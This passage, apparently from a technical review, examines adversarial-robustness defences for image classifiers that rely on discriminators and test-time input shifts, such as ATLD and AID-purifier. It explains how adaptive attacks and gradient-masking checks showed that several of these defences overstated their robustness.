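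On the larger datasets, the method's lead depends on the baseline. Wang and colleagues' method scores 27.9% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, ahead of TRADES at 21.1% but behind the LBGAT defence at 29.3%. On Tiny-ImageNet, it scores 20.6% and TRADES 12.6%. The TRADES and adversarial training scores for these two datasets are identical to those in the AFD paper, so the comparison uses the same weak baselines. The Tiny-ImageNet comparison also mixes resolutions, because Bashivan and colleagues had shrunk the images to 32×32 pixels, whereas Wang and colleagues describe them as 64×64. Zhou and colleagues' TRADES networks reached 17.1% with ResNet-18 and 18.5% with a wider network, which would reduce the method's lead on Tiny-ImageNet from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

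Several other gains come from weaker tests. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Wang and colleagues report an improvement of about 3 points over the best competitor under PGD and CW attacks. On Imagenette, which has ten classes of larger photographs, they used only PGD and found improvements of 0.6 to 7.3 points across three network designs. They did not test a version without the discriminator, so its contribution to any of these results is unknown.

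Wang and colleagues also used the discriminator to detect adversarial examples. It identified 99.9% of one kind of image and 100% of the other, so they propose using an undefended network to classify the images that the discriminator judges clean. This raises clean accuracy from 83.5% to 96.2% and lowers accuracy under PGD by only 0.1 points. However, the attack in this test tried to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the discriminator could also try to make it judge the image clean. If this succeeded, the image would go to the undefended network, which has zero accuracy under PGD.

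### Alignment without a discriminator

Zhou and colleagues pursue a similar separation without a discriminator. They fine-tune an ordinary pre-trained network on PGD examples for 20 epochs. Two linear layers split the perturbed features into an "intrinsic" part and a "confused" part. Training makes the confused part predict the most likely wrong class and pushes the intrinsic part away from it. Another loss pulls the intrinsic part of each perturbed image toward the frozen original network's features for the same clean image, so the comparison is paired. At test time, the layer for the intrinsic part merges into the linear classifier, so the network has no extra components.

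On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, plain adversarial fine-tuning scores 45.5% under AutoAttack. Adding the separation alone raises this to 46.9%, adding the alignment with clean features alone gives 46.8%, and adding both gives 47.4%. These gains are modest, but they hold under a strong attack, and the comparison isolates the effect of each component. TRADES scores higher on this network, at 48.5%, but its clean accuracy is 2.5 points lower. With a wider network, Zhou and colleagues' method scores 51.6% and TRADES scores 49.2%.

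Zhou and colleagues also found that a smaller gap between clean and perturbed features does not always mean more robustness. The largest difference in any coordinate was 0.236 for plain fine-tuning and 0.453 for ARREST, another fine-tuning method, yet ARREST scored slightly higher under AutoAttack (46.2%). Their own method had the smallest gap, 0.212, and the best score of the three. These raw distances depend on the scale of the features, which may differ between networks.

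The method separates intrinsic features from confused ones poorly. On unmodified CIFAR-100 images, the supposedly confused features alone give 58.2% accuracy, compared with 65.7% for the intrinsic ones, so much of what the method removes is useful for classification.

*Robust Alignment* questions the goal of matching itself. Wang, Ye and colleagues argue that a network's features should change when its input changes, as long as the predicted label stays the same. Forcing different inputs to have the same features would make the decision boundary needlessly complicated and lower clean accuracy. For an image $x$ and a perturbation $\Delta$, they ask that every hidden layer $h$ satisfy

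$$h(x+\mu\Delta)-h(x) = \mu\,\big(h(x+\Delta)-h(x)\big), \qquad 0\le\mu\le1.$$

The features should move along a straight line as the perturbation grows. Features that do not move also satisfy this equation, so the definition allows perfect matching but does not require it.

The work starts from an experiment on CIFAR-10 with images near the decision boundary, defined as correctly classified images that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can push across it. Shrinking or removing the training perturbations of these images hardly changed robustness, and small perturbations improved clean accuracy. Doing the same to the remaining images made the network much less robust.

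The resulting method, RAAT, perturbs the boundary images less and adds a loss based on two altered copies of each image. This loss encourages the prediction for a mixture of the two perturbed copies to equal the same mixture of the predictions for the unperturbed copies. Even if the features move, the loss keeps the outputs for clean and perturbed images close, much like the penalty in TRADES.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT scores 47.9% under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. The best of the four baselines scores 47.7%, and the difference is within the variation between runs. A version built on a stronger training method and using a related network reaches 51.7%, which is 0.9 points above the best previous result. These results show that strict matching is not necessary for competitive robustness, but the differences are too small to show that matching is harmful.

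The following table compares each method on CIFAR-10 with the TRADES result from the same paper, in percentage points:

| Method | Discriminator | Lead over TRADES, PGD | Lead over TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFD, standard | Yes | −9.0 | −9.0 |
| AFD, Wasserstein | Yes | +6.1 | −6.2 |
| CADA | Yes | +16.7 | Not reported |
| Robust, non-robust and domain-specific features | Yes | +5.2 | +0.9 |
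| Fine-tuning with separation, ResNet-18 | No | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| Fine-tuning with separation, wider network | No | +3.6 | +2.4 |
| RAAT, ResNet-18 | No | +1.6 | +0.3 |

The method with the largest lead under AutoAttack has no discriminator. AutoAttack is a general-purpose test, so an attack designed for a particular defence might lower these scores further. Zhou and colleagues say they designed no such attack because their extra layer becomes part of the classifier.

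### Discriminators that match other domains

A discriminator can also align domains that have nothing to do with attacks, but this evidently does not make the features insensitive to attacks. In *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Desale, Mishra and Sinha (2026) include a network whose discriminator matches features between picture styles such as photographs, paintings and sketches. Across six pairs of styles, its clean accuracy was between 74% and 92%. Under PGD with a small budget of 2/255, it fell to between 0.5% and 26%. A version with adversarial training kept between 55% and 80% under the same attack.

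Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied this question for malware detectors. Their detector converts each program into an image and classifies it with a ResNet-18. A discriminator aligns the features of older, labeled programs with those of newer programs, few of which are labeled, so that the detector keeps up as malware changes. Li and colleagues retrained the detector each month and tested it on malware from the following month, over five periods.

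The metric is the attack success rate, the share of detected malware that escapes detection after an attack. Without a defence, PGD on the image succeeded every time, even at a perturbation budget of 2/255. MalGuise, a black-box attack that alters the program file but preserves its function, succeeded 13% of the time.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the detector on perturbed inputs. For the newer programs, they used PGD to maximise a weighted sum of the classification loss and the discriminator's measure of the gap between old and new programs. This combines the aim of a pointwise attack with one similar to ATLD's, although the discriminator still separates old programs from new ones, not clean from perturbed. After fine-tuning with only the newer programs perturbed, PGD attacks succeeded 28.6% of the time. Perturbing the older programs as well lowered this to as little as 3.2%.

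Adversarial training protected the detectors only against attacks close to those used in training. When Li and colleagues trained the best variant with a budget of 2/255 and attacked it with 8/255, PGD succeeded 70% of the time at one of the detector's standard settings. Training with the larger budget reduced this to 9%. Against MalGuise, detectors trained on PGD were mostly no better than the undefended one, and sometimes worse. MalGuise succeeded only 3% to 5% of the time against detectors trained on it, but PGD still succeeded against them every time.

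These tests used between 54 and 541 malware samples each, and PGD was the only white-box attack, so the low attack success rates may understate the models' vulnerability. The defense's failures are more certain, because a successful attack proves a weakness. PGD changes every pixel slightly, whereas MalGuise changes a few parts of the file, and the benefit of aligning features under one attack did not carry over to the other.

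## Using the discriminator at test time, and what stronger attacks found

Most of these methods discard the discriminator after training, but ATLD also uses it at test time. Before classifying each image, ATLD takes one gradient step that changes the image so that the discriminator rates its features as more likely to be clean. Qian and colleagues report that ATLD with this step reaches 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, higher than any other defence in their comparison. When Croce and colleagues attacked the classifier and the test-time step together, accuracy fell to 12.6%.

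### Inference with Manifold Transformation

Qian and colleagues call the test-time step Inference with Manifold Transformation (IMT). It looks for the small shift $r$ that most reduces the discriminator's "perturbed" score, and approximates the answer with one signed gradient step:

$$r^* = \arg\min_{\|r\|_\infty\le\epsilon_d} \log D_0(f(x+r)), \qquad x^t = x - \epsilon_d\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \log D_0(f(x))\big).$$

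The classifier then labels $x^t$ instead of $x$. The step that produces $x^t$ is the same one that creates an LMAE, but with the sign reversed. It needs no label, so it works on images whose class is unknown.

The ATLD paper's formulas limit the shift to the attacker's budget, $\epsilon$, but according to Croce and colleagues, the experiments used $\epsilon_d = 2\epsilon$, or 16/255. The defence can therefore move each pixel twice as far as the attacker can, and $x^t$ may differ from the original clean image by up to 24/255.

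Qian and colleagues report three variants:

- ATLD− classifies the image directly, without IMT.
- ATLD applies the full step to every image.
- ATLD+ halves the step when the discriminator's score lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

The documentation of the official code, *ATLD pytorch*, confirms that all three use the same trained network. Any difference between their scores therefore comes from the test-time step alone.

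The ATLD+ rule doesn't quite match the paper's general description of IMT, which gives the full step to images scoring above a threshold and a smaller step to those below it. Under the ATLD+ rule, an image with a score of 0.1 still gets the full step, even though the discriminator confidently classifies it as clean.

The argument for IMT is that clean features have a simpler distribution than perturbed ones and lie further from the decision boundary, so an image becomes easier to classify as it moves toward them. This helps if the image moves toward the clean features of its own class. In the one-dimensional example with classes at $-0.5$ and $+0.5$ and a boundary at 0, suppose the discriminator's score is highest at 0 and lowest at the two clean positions. If an attack has moved an image of the left class to $+0.1$, the score falls to the right, so IMT moves the image toward $+0.5$ and it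 remains misclassified even though its score improves. IMT can correct such an image only if the attack has left a trace in the features that makes the discriminator's score fall toward the correct class.

### The results that Qian and colleagues reported

The table gives accuracy in percent at $\epsilon = 8/255$, with 20 steps for PGD and CW. A dash means the paper has no figure for that network.

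| Dataset | Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 85.7 | 54.9 | 44.9 | 45.7 | – |
| | Feature Scattering | 90.0 | 78.4 | 70.5 | 62.4 | 36.6 |
| | ATLD− | 93.3 | 87.9 | 73.6 | 67.6 | – |
| | ATLD | 86.4 | 84.6 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| | ATLD+ | 90.8 | 84.4 | 79.8 | 79.3 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 59.9 | 28.5 | 22.6 | 23.2 | – |
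| | Feature Scattering | 73.9 | 61.0 | 47.2 | 34.6 | – |
| | ATLD− | 74.9 | 57.9 | 48.4 | 40.5 | – |
| | ATLD | 63.2 | 56.6 | 53.3 | 50.8 | 31.1 |
| | ATLD+ | 68.2 | 56.6 | 50.7 | 46.9 | 32.4 |
| SVHN | Adversarial training | 93.9 | 68.4 | 47.9 | 48.7 | – |
| | Feature Scattering | 96.2 | 83.5 | 62.9 | 61.3 | – |
| | ATLD− | 96.9 | 93.3 | 68.4 | 66.3 | – |
| | ATLD | 85.9 | 89.1 | 79.9 | 79.4 | – |
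| | ATLD+ | 92.4 | 90.3 | 78.3 | 77.5 | – |

Comparing ATLD− with ATLD isolates the effect of IMT. The full step raises accuracy under PGD by 5 to 12 points and under CW by 10 to 13 points, but it lowers clean accuracy by 7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 12 points on the other two datasets. ATLD+ recovers more than 40% of the lost clean accuracy, with little loss of accuracy under attack except on CIFAR-100.

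The AutoAttack results look even better. On CIFAR-10, ATLD+ reached 70.6% using only the standard dataset. The best competitors in the ATLD paper reached 57.2% without additional data and 65.9% with it.

Qian and colleagues don't give an AutoAttack figure for ATLD−, but they acknowledge that AutoAttack and RayS defeat it. They conjecture that a method based on the global structure of the data may miss local perturbations that PGD cannot find. They conclude that the choice to use IMT may depend on which attacks one wants to resist, and leave the question to future work. If their figures were right, almost all of ATLD's robustness to strong attacks would come from a single gradient step at test time.

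### Warning signs in the tables

An attacker can leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the best possible attack cannot exceed accuracy on clean images. On SVHN, however, ATLD classifies 85.9% of clean images correctly and 89.1% of images perturbed by FGSM. FGSM can raise accuracy because it always takes its full step, but an attack that raises it by three points evidently does not target the errors of the complete defence. A likely reason for the increase is that IMT also shifts clean images, which have no perturbation to remove, and pushes some of them across a decision boundary.

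More telling is a comparison with attacks that make no use of ATLD's weights. Qian and colleagues also tested their networks on adversarial examples made for other networks, one of which had undergone standard adversarial training. The table compares the accuracy of ATLD with IMT under two versions of 20-step PGD:

| Dataset | White-box PGD | PGD examples made for an adversarially trained network |
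|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.5 | 61.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.3 | 37.2 |
| SVHN | 79.9 | 61.6 |

Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks on all three datasets, by 16 to 18 points, which is a well-known sign of gradient masking. A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, so the gap cannot arise because black-box attacks are harder to defend against. Qian and colleagues suggest this as a partial explanation for SVHN, where adversarial training beat ATLD− in some of the black-box tests.

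In the same tests, IMT lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 66% (ATLD−) to 61.6% (ATLD) when the PGD examples are transferred from an adversarially trained network, although it helps against examples computed with ATLD's own gradients. Qian and colleagues note this negative effect on black-box results.

ATLD's accuracy also keeps falling as attacks get longer. On CIFAR-10, it is 79.5% with 20 steps of PGD, 77.1% with 40 and 74.2% with 100, whereas the accuracy of standard adversarial training stays between 44.8% and 44.9%. On SVHN, ATLD− loses 13 points between 20 and 100 steps. If accuracy is still falling when an attack stops, the result is a poor estimate of worst-case accuracy.

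RayS lowers ATLD's accuracy more than PGD or CW does, even though it uses only predicted labels and should be weaker than an attack with gradients. On CIFAR-100, ATLD's accuracy is 42.0% under RayS, compared with 53.4% under PGD and 49.8% under CW, both with 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy is about 4 points lower under RayS than under either of the other attacks. RayS also lowers ATLD+'s accuracy the most on CIFAR-100, but not on CIFAR-10, where ATLD+ keeps 81.7% accuracy under RayS.

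### The joint attack on classifier and discriminator

Qian and colleagues did consider an attacker who knows about the discriminator. In one test, 20 steps of PGD or CW used the discriminator's loss together with the classifier's. In another, the attack first took 20 steps against the classifier and then one against the discriminator. The results on CIFAR-10, all under PGD and in percent, were:

| Attack | ATLD− | ATLD | ATLD+ |
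|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 73.6 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| Both losses together | 75.5 | 80.4 | 80.3 |
| Classifier, then one step on the discriminator | 87.4 | 81.2 | 83.5 |

Adding the discriminator makes the attack weaker in every case. The extra step in the last row raises the accuracy of ATLD− by 14 points, undoing much of the preceding attack. An attack that takes the defence into account should do at least as well as one that ignores it, and if it does worse, it has the wrong objective. Qian and colleagues instead read these results as a sign of high robustness.

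The attacker's aim is for the classifier to mislabel the image that IMT produces. If $T(x) = x^t$ denotes the test-time step, the objective is

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(\theta, T(x'), y\big).$$

The joint attack instead raises two losses at $x'$ itself. Changing the discriminator's score at $x'$ matters only if it changes where IMT moves the image, and the classifier's loss at $x'$ may be a poor predictor of its loss at a point 16/255 away.

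### The attack on the complete defence

Croce and colleagues used the official code and the released network. They first attacked ATLD− with AutoPGD (APGD), using cross-entropy and a second loss that targets each of the nine wrong classes in turn and does not change when the logits are rescaled. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 7.7%, compared with 65.4% under 100-step CW in the original evaluation.

Croce and colleagues then turned to the full defence, ATLD+. They noticed that adversarial examples made on ATLD− were less effective against it than examples made on a network with standard adversarial training. In the ATLD paper, ATLD+ has 79.8% accuracy on CW examples made on ATLD− and 65.1% on those made on the standard adversarially trained network. Since ATLD− has the same weights as ATLD+, its examples should transfer better than those of an unrelated network. Croce and colleagues inferred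 that ATLD− obfuscates its gradients, so they raised the number of random restarts to 100.

Their only change to the code was to let gradients pass through the IMT step. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attack needs is

$$\nabla_x L(T(x)) = J_T(x)^\top \, \nabla L\big|_{T(x)}, \qquad J_T(x) = I - \epsilon_d \,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\log D_0(f(x))\big).$$

The sign function is flat except where it jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and $J_T$ is the identity matrix, ignoring pixels that IMT clips at the edge of the valid range. The gradient of the complete defence at $x$ is therefore the classifier's gradient at the shifted image. An attacker can use an existing gradient-based attack that, in each iteration, applies IMT, computes the gradient at the result and uses it to update the unshifted image.

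This attack reduced the accuracy of ATLD+ to 12.6%. The test-time step therefore adds at most about 5 points to the measured accuracy of ATLD−, whereas the original AutoAttack figures would imply a gain of about 63. Part of this difference may arise because IMT makes the attack's search harder. Standard adversarial training reached 44.0% under AutoAttack in the ATLD paper's comparison, so ATLD+ is much less robust than the method it was meant to improve on.

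Croce and colleagues list 65.07% as the accuracy that Qian and colleagues reported, and connect it with AutoAttack. In the ATLD paper, however, 65.07% is the accuracy of ATLD+ on CW examples made for the adversarially trained network, and the AutoAttack figure is 70.6%. The re-evaluated accuracy is 58 points below that AutoAttack figure and 52 points below the lowest result for ATLD+ in the original CIFAR-10 tables.

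The re-evaluation covers only ATLD+ on CIFAR-10. The plain ATLD variant uses the same weights and differs only in that it never halves the step, so it is unlikely to do much better. The CIFAR-100 and SVHN networks were trained with the same method and show the same warning signs, but their accuracy under an attack on the full defence could differ.

*ATLD pytorch* includes no response to these findings. Croce and colleagues thank the researchers whose defences they tested for answering questions, but do not mention any objection to the results. The *ATLD pytorch* documentation helps explain the original AutoAttack figure. According to it, the AutoAttack script prints accuracy only for ATLD−, and the accuracy for ATLD comes from the separate IMT code. This implies that AutoAttack searched for adversarial examples against the classifier alone, and that IMT then processed the resulting images.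 Croce and colleagues likewise describe the original evaluation of the full defence as a transfer of attacks from static models, which classify an image without any optimisation at test time.

### Why AutoAttack can mislead when a model changes its input

AutoAttack is reliable for many static networks, but two of its defaults cause problems when its images are passed to a defence with a test-time step.

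The first is that AutoAttack returns the original image if it finds no adversarial example or if the network already misclassified the image. This is harmless for a static network, whose answer on that image is already known. But a test-time defence then receives an unperturbed image when it should have received the most harmful perturbation the search could find. That perturbation might have fooled the full defence even though it did not fool the static network.

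Croce and colleagues measured this effect on a defence that inserts a layer based on a differential equation into a TRADES network. The static network had 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. When they passed AutoAttack's output images to the full defence, its accuracy was 60.9%, an apparent gain of 7 points. When they instead passed on the highest-loss images that APGD found, successful or not, its accuracy was 52.2%, lower than the static network's.

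The second default is that AutoAttack stops once it has changed the label, without trying to increase the network's confidence in the wrong answer. The resulting image may lie only just across the decision boundary, where IMT's step of up to 16/255 could easily bring it back. This default probably matters more than the first for ATLD, because APGD alone fools ATLD− on all but 7.7% of images, so few of the images that AutoAttack passed to IMT can have been left unperturbed by a failed search.

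Running AutoAttack on the full defence may not solve the problem. If the code treats the shifted image as a new input, no gradient reaches the original image. Iterative steps can also make gradients vanish or explode, and a random step makes the defence behave differently each time it runs. Croce and colleagues explain that the RobustBench leaderboard therefore excludes models that optimise during inference. Of the three ATLD variants, only ATLD− would qualify.

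Croce and colleagues recommend several checks, some of which would have exposed ATLD's problem without a new attack. One is to transfer high-loss perturbations, including unsuccessful ones, from the static network and from unrelated robust networks. Another is to use black-box attacks to confirm that the complete defence is more robust than the static network inside it. They also advise running strong white-box attacks on the whole defence, using BPDA where a step has no usable gradient. If a step is random, they advise averaging over many runs or fixing the random seed.

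One defence, which raises the classifier's confidence in its own prediction at test time, shows why the black-box check is useful. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.2%. Under RayS, a black-box attack that ignores confidence, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the test-time step, so the step only hindered attacks that rely on confidence.

### Feature Scattering and the weakness of ATLD−

IMT doesn't explain ATLD−'s drop from 65.4% to 7.7%, because this network uses standard inference at test time. Feature Scattering's accuracy also drops under stronger attacks, but less sharply. On CIFAR-10, it is 70.5% under 20-step PGD, 60.6% under 100-step CW and 36.6% under AutoAttack. The ATLD paper reports that standard adversarial training is 26 points less accurate than Feature Scattering under PGD, but it is 7 points more accurate under AutoAttack.

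Qian and colleagues built their code on the released code for Feature Scattering. Both methods perturb each training image with a single full-sized step, choose the step to separate sets of features, and train the classifier with strong label smoothing. Any of these choices could contribute to the weakness. Croce and colleagues only infer that ATLD− obfuscates its gradients and do not identify the cause, so the explanations below are conjectures.

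Single-step training is one possible explanation. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with FGSM at large budgets were not robust to PGD, and ATLD's single step may likewise miss the perturbations that harm the classifier most. This would explain why such perturbations exist, but not why 100 steps of CW fail to find most of them.

Label smoothing could partly explain why CW failed. ATLD's smoothing rate of 0.5 spreads about half of the target probability equally over the wrong classes, which trains the model to give them nearly equal logits. At each step, an untargeted CW attack pushes the image toward the wrong class with the highest logit. If several classes are almost tied, the leading class may change from step to step, and successive steps may pull the image in different directions. Targeting one wrong class at a time avoids this. Croce and colleagues' attack included a targeted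 loss, but they report only the combined result of their two losses, so it is unclear how much the targeted loss contributed.

A third possibility is that an attack that follows only the final loss stalls where the latent features could still guide it. *LAFEAT*, which introduces an attack based on hidden-layer features and names Feature Scattering among the defences it considers, suggests that the loss can be flat around an image even when the latent features are not. In defences that claim to stabilise features, the features may therefore look stable only because PGD failed to move them.

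One could separate these explanations by training ATLD with a multi-step search, with less label smoothing, or with both, and testing each version with APGD. Neither the ATLD paper nor the re-evaluation includes this comparison.

### AID-purifier

ATLD+ combines a weak classifier with a discriminator, so its failure does not show how a similar test-time step would affect a robust classifier. AID-purifier, which Hwang and colleagues proposed in 2021, provides better evidence on this. They train a discriminator to recognise perturbed inputs from the hidden activations of a fixed, pretrained classifier. At test time, about ten PGD steps adjust the image to lower the discriminator's estimated probability that it is perturbed, and the classifier then labels the result.

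Croce and colleagues tested AID-purifier on networks with standard adversarial training. They compared the accuracy of the static network under AutoAttack with that of the purified network, first on adversarial examples transferred from the static network and then under APGD with BPDA on the complete defence. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 images, with a budget of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 12/255 for SVHN:

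| Network and attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static network | 49.3 | 23.3 | 10.5 |
| Purified, transferred attack | 56.0 | 32.3 | 62.0 |
| Purified, direct attack | 43.8 | 18.2 | 29.1 |

The purifier seems to help on every dataset under the transferred attack, but under the direct attack it lowers the CIFAR networks' robustness by about 5 points.

The purifier improves on the static network only on SVHN, where the static network is very weak. With 1,000 iterations and 10 restarts, the direct attack reduced the purified accuracy further, from 29.1% to 25.0%. Croce and colleagues add that ordinary adversarial training can produce an SVHN classifier with more than 40% robust accuracy, so a better static network would have outperformed the purifier.

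Hwang and colleagues had also tried an adaptive attack, which increased a weighted combination of the classification loss and the discriminator's output. Like Qian and colleagues' joint attack, it was no more effective than an attack that ignored the discriminator. Both attacks tried to fool the discriminator as well as the classifier, but the defenses used the discriminator to determine how to change the image before classifying it.

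A purifier can weaken a robust classifier because it changes the image, and an attacker can influence that change. IMT, for example, moves each pixel in a direction that depends on the sign of the discriminator's gradient at that pixel. Where the gradient is close to zero, a tiny perturbation can reverse the sign, and the defence then moves the pixel the other way by its full step. An attacker who could control many pixels this way could use the defender's budget as well as their own. Neither paper tests whether attacks on these two defences work like this, but it would explain a purified network doing worse than the static one.

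The same pattern holds across the nine test-time defences that Croce and colleagues examined, most of which use no discriminator of this kind. Five were built on robust static networks. Four of these made the network weaker, and the fifth did not improve it. The four defences built on weak static networks, including ATLD+, raised accuracy but stayed below 34%. Four of the nine lost more than half of their reported accuracy.

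### The cost of the test-time step

Qian and colleagues report that classifying the clean CIFAR-10 test images takes 25 seconds with or without IMT, and call the extra time negligible compared with reading the data and moving it to the graphics card. Croce and colleagues measured an inference time four times that of the static network.

The second figure is closer to what the computation requires. IMT needs a forward and a backward pass through both the feature map and the large discriminator, then another forward pass to classify the shifted image. The two measurements are compatible only if data handling took nearly all of the 25 seconds. That may have been true in one test setup, but it would not be in a system where the network's computation is the bottleneck.

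ATLD is still relatively fast for such a defence. AID-purifier multiplied inference time by 40, and the slowest of the nine multiplied it by 518. Evaluating a defence also takes longer, because each attack step has to run the whole procedure. A slow defence can therefore seem robust only because its evaluators lacked the time or compute for a thorough attack.

### ATLD's claim against the RobustBench record

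RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their lowest accuracy under any known attack, and also lists their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its maintainers invite attacks tailored to particular models, especially models whose accuracy AutoAttack flags as a possible overestimate.

ATLD's claim looks unusual beside a copy of the CIFAR-10 table from about 2024, which Carlini used for a data-extraction task in *Initial Query*. The leading network, with 71.07% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy, was a very large residual network trained with 50 million additional synthetic images, a thousand times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The runner-up also used 50 million synthetic images and reached 70.69% robust accuracy. The 2021 claim for ATLD+ was 70.6% robust accuracy without any additional data.

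On CIFAR-100, the leading entry in April 2026 had a robust accuracy of 42.66%, again with a very large network and 50 million synthetic images. The second entry adds an operation that makes the network's features sparser. Its accuracy of 44.78% under AutoAttack would have put it first, but APGD combined with BPDA reduced that to 42.25%. This correction is much smaller than ATLD's.
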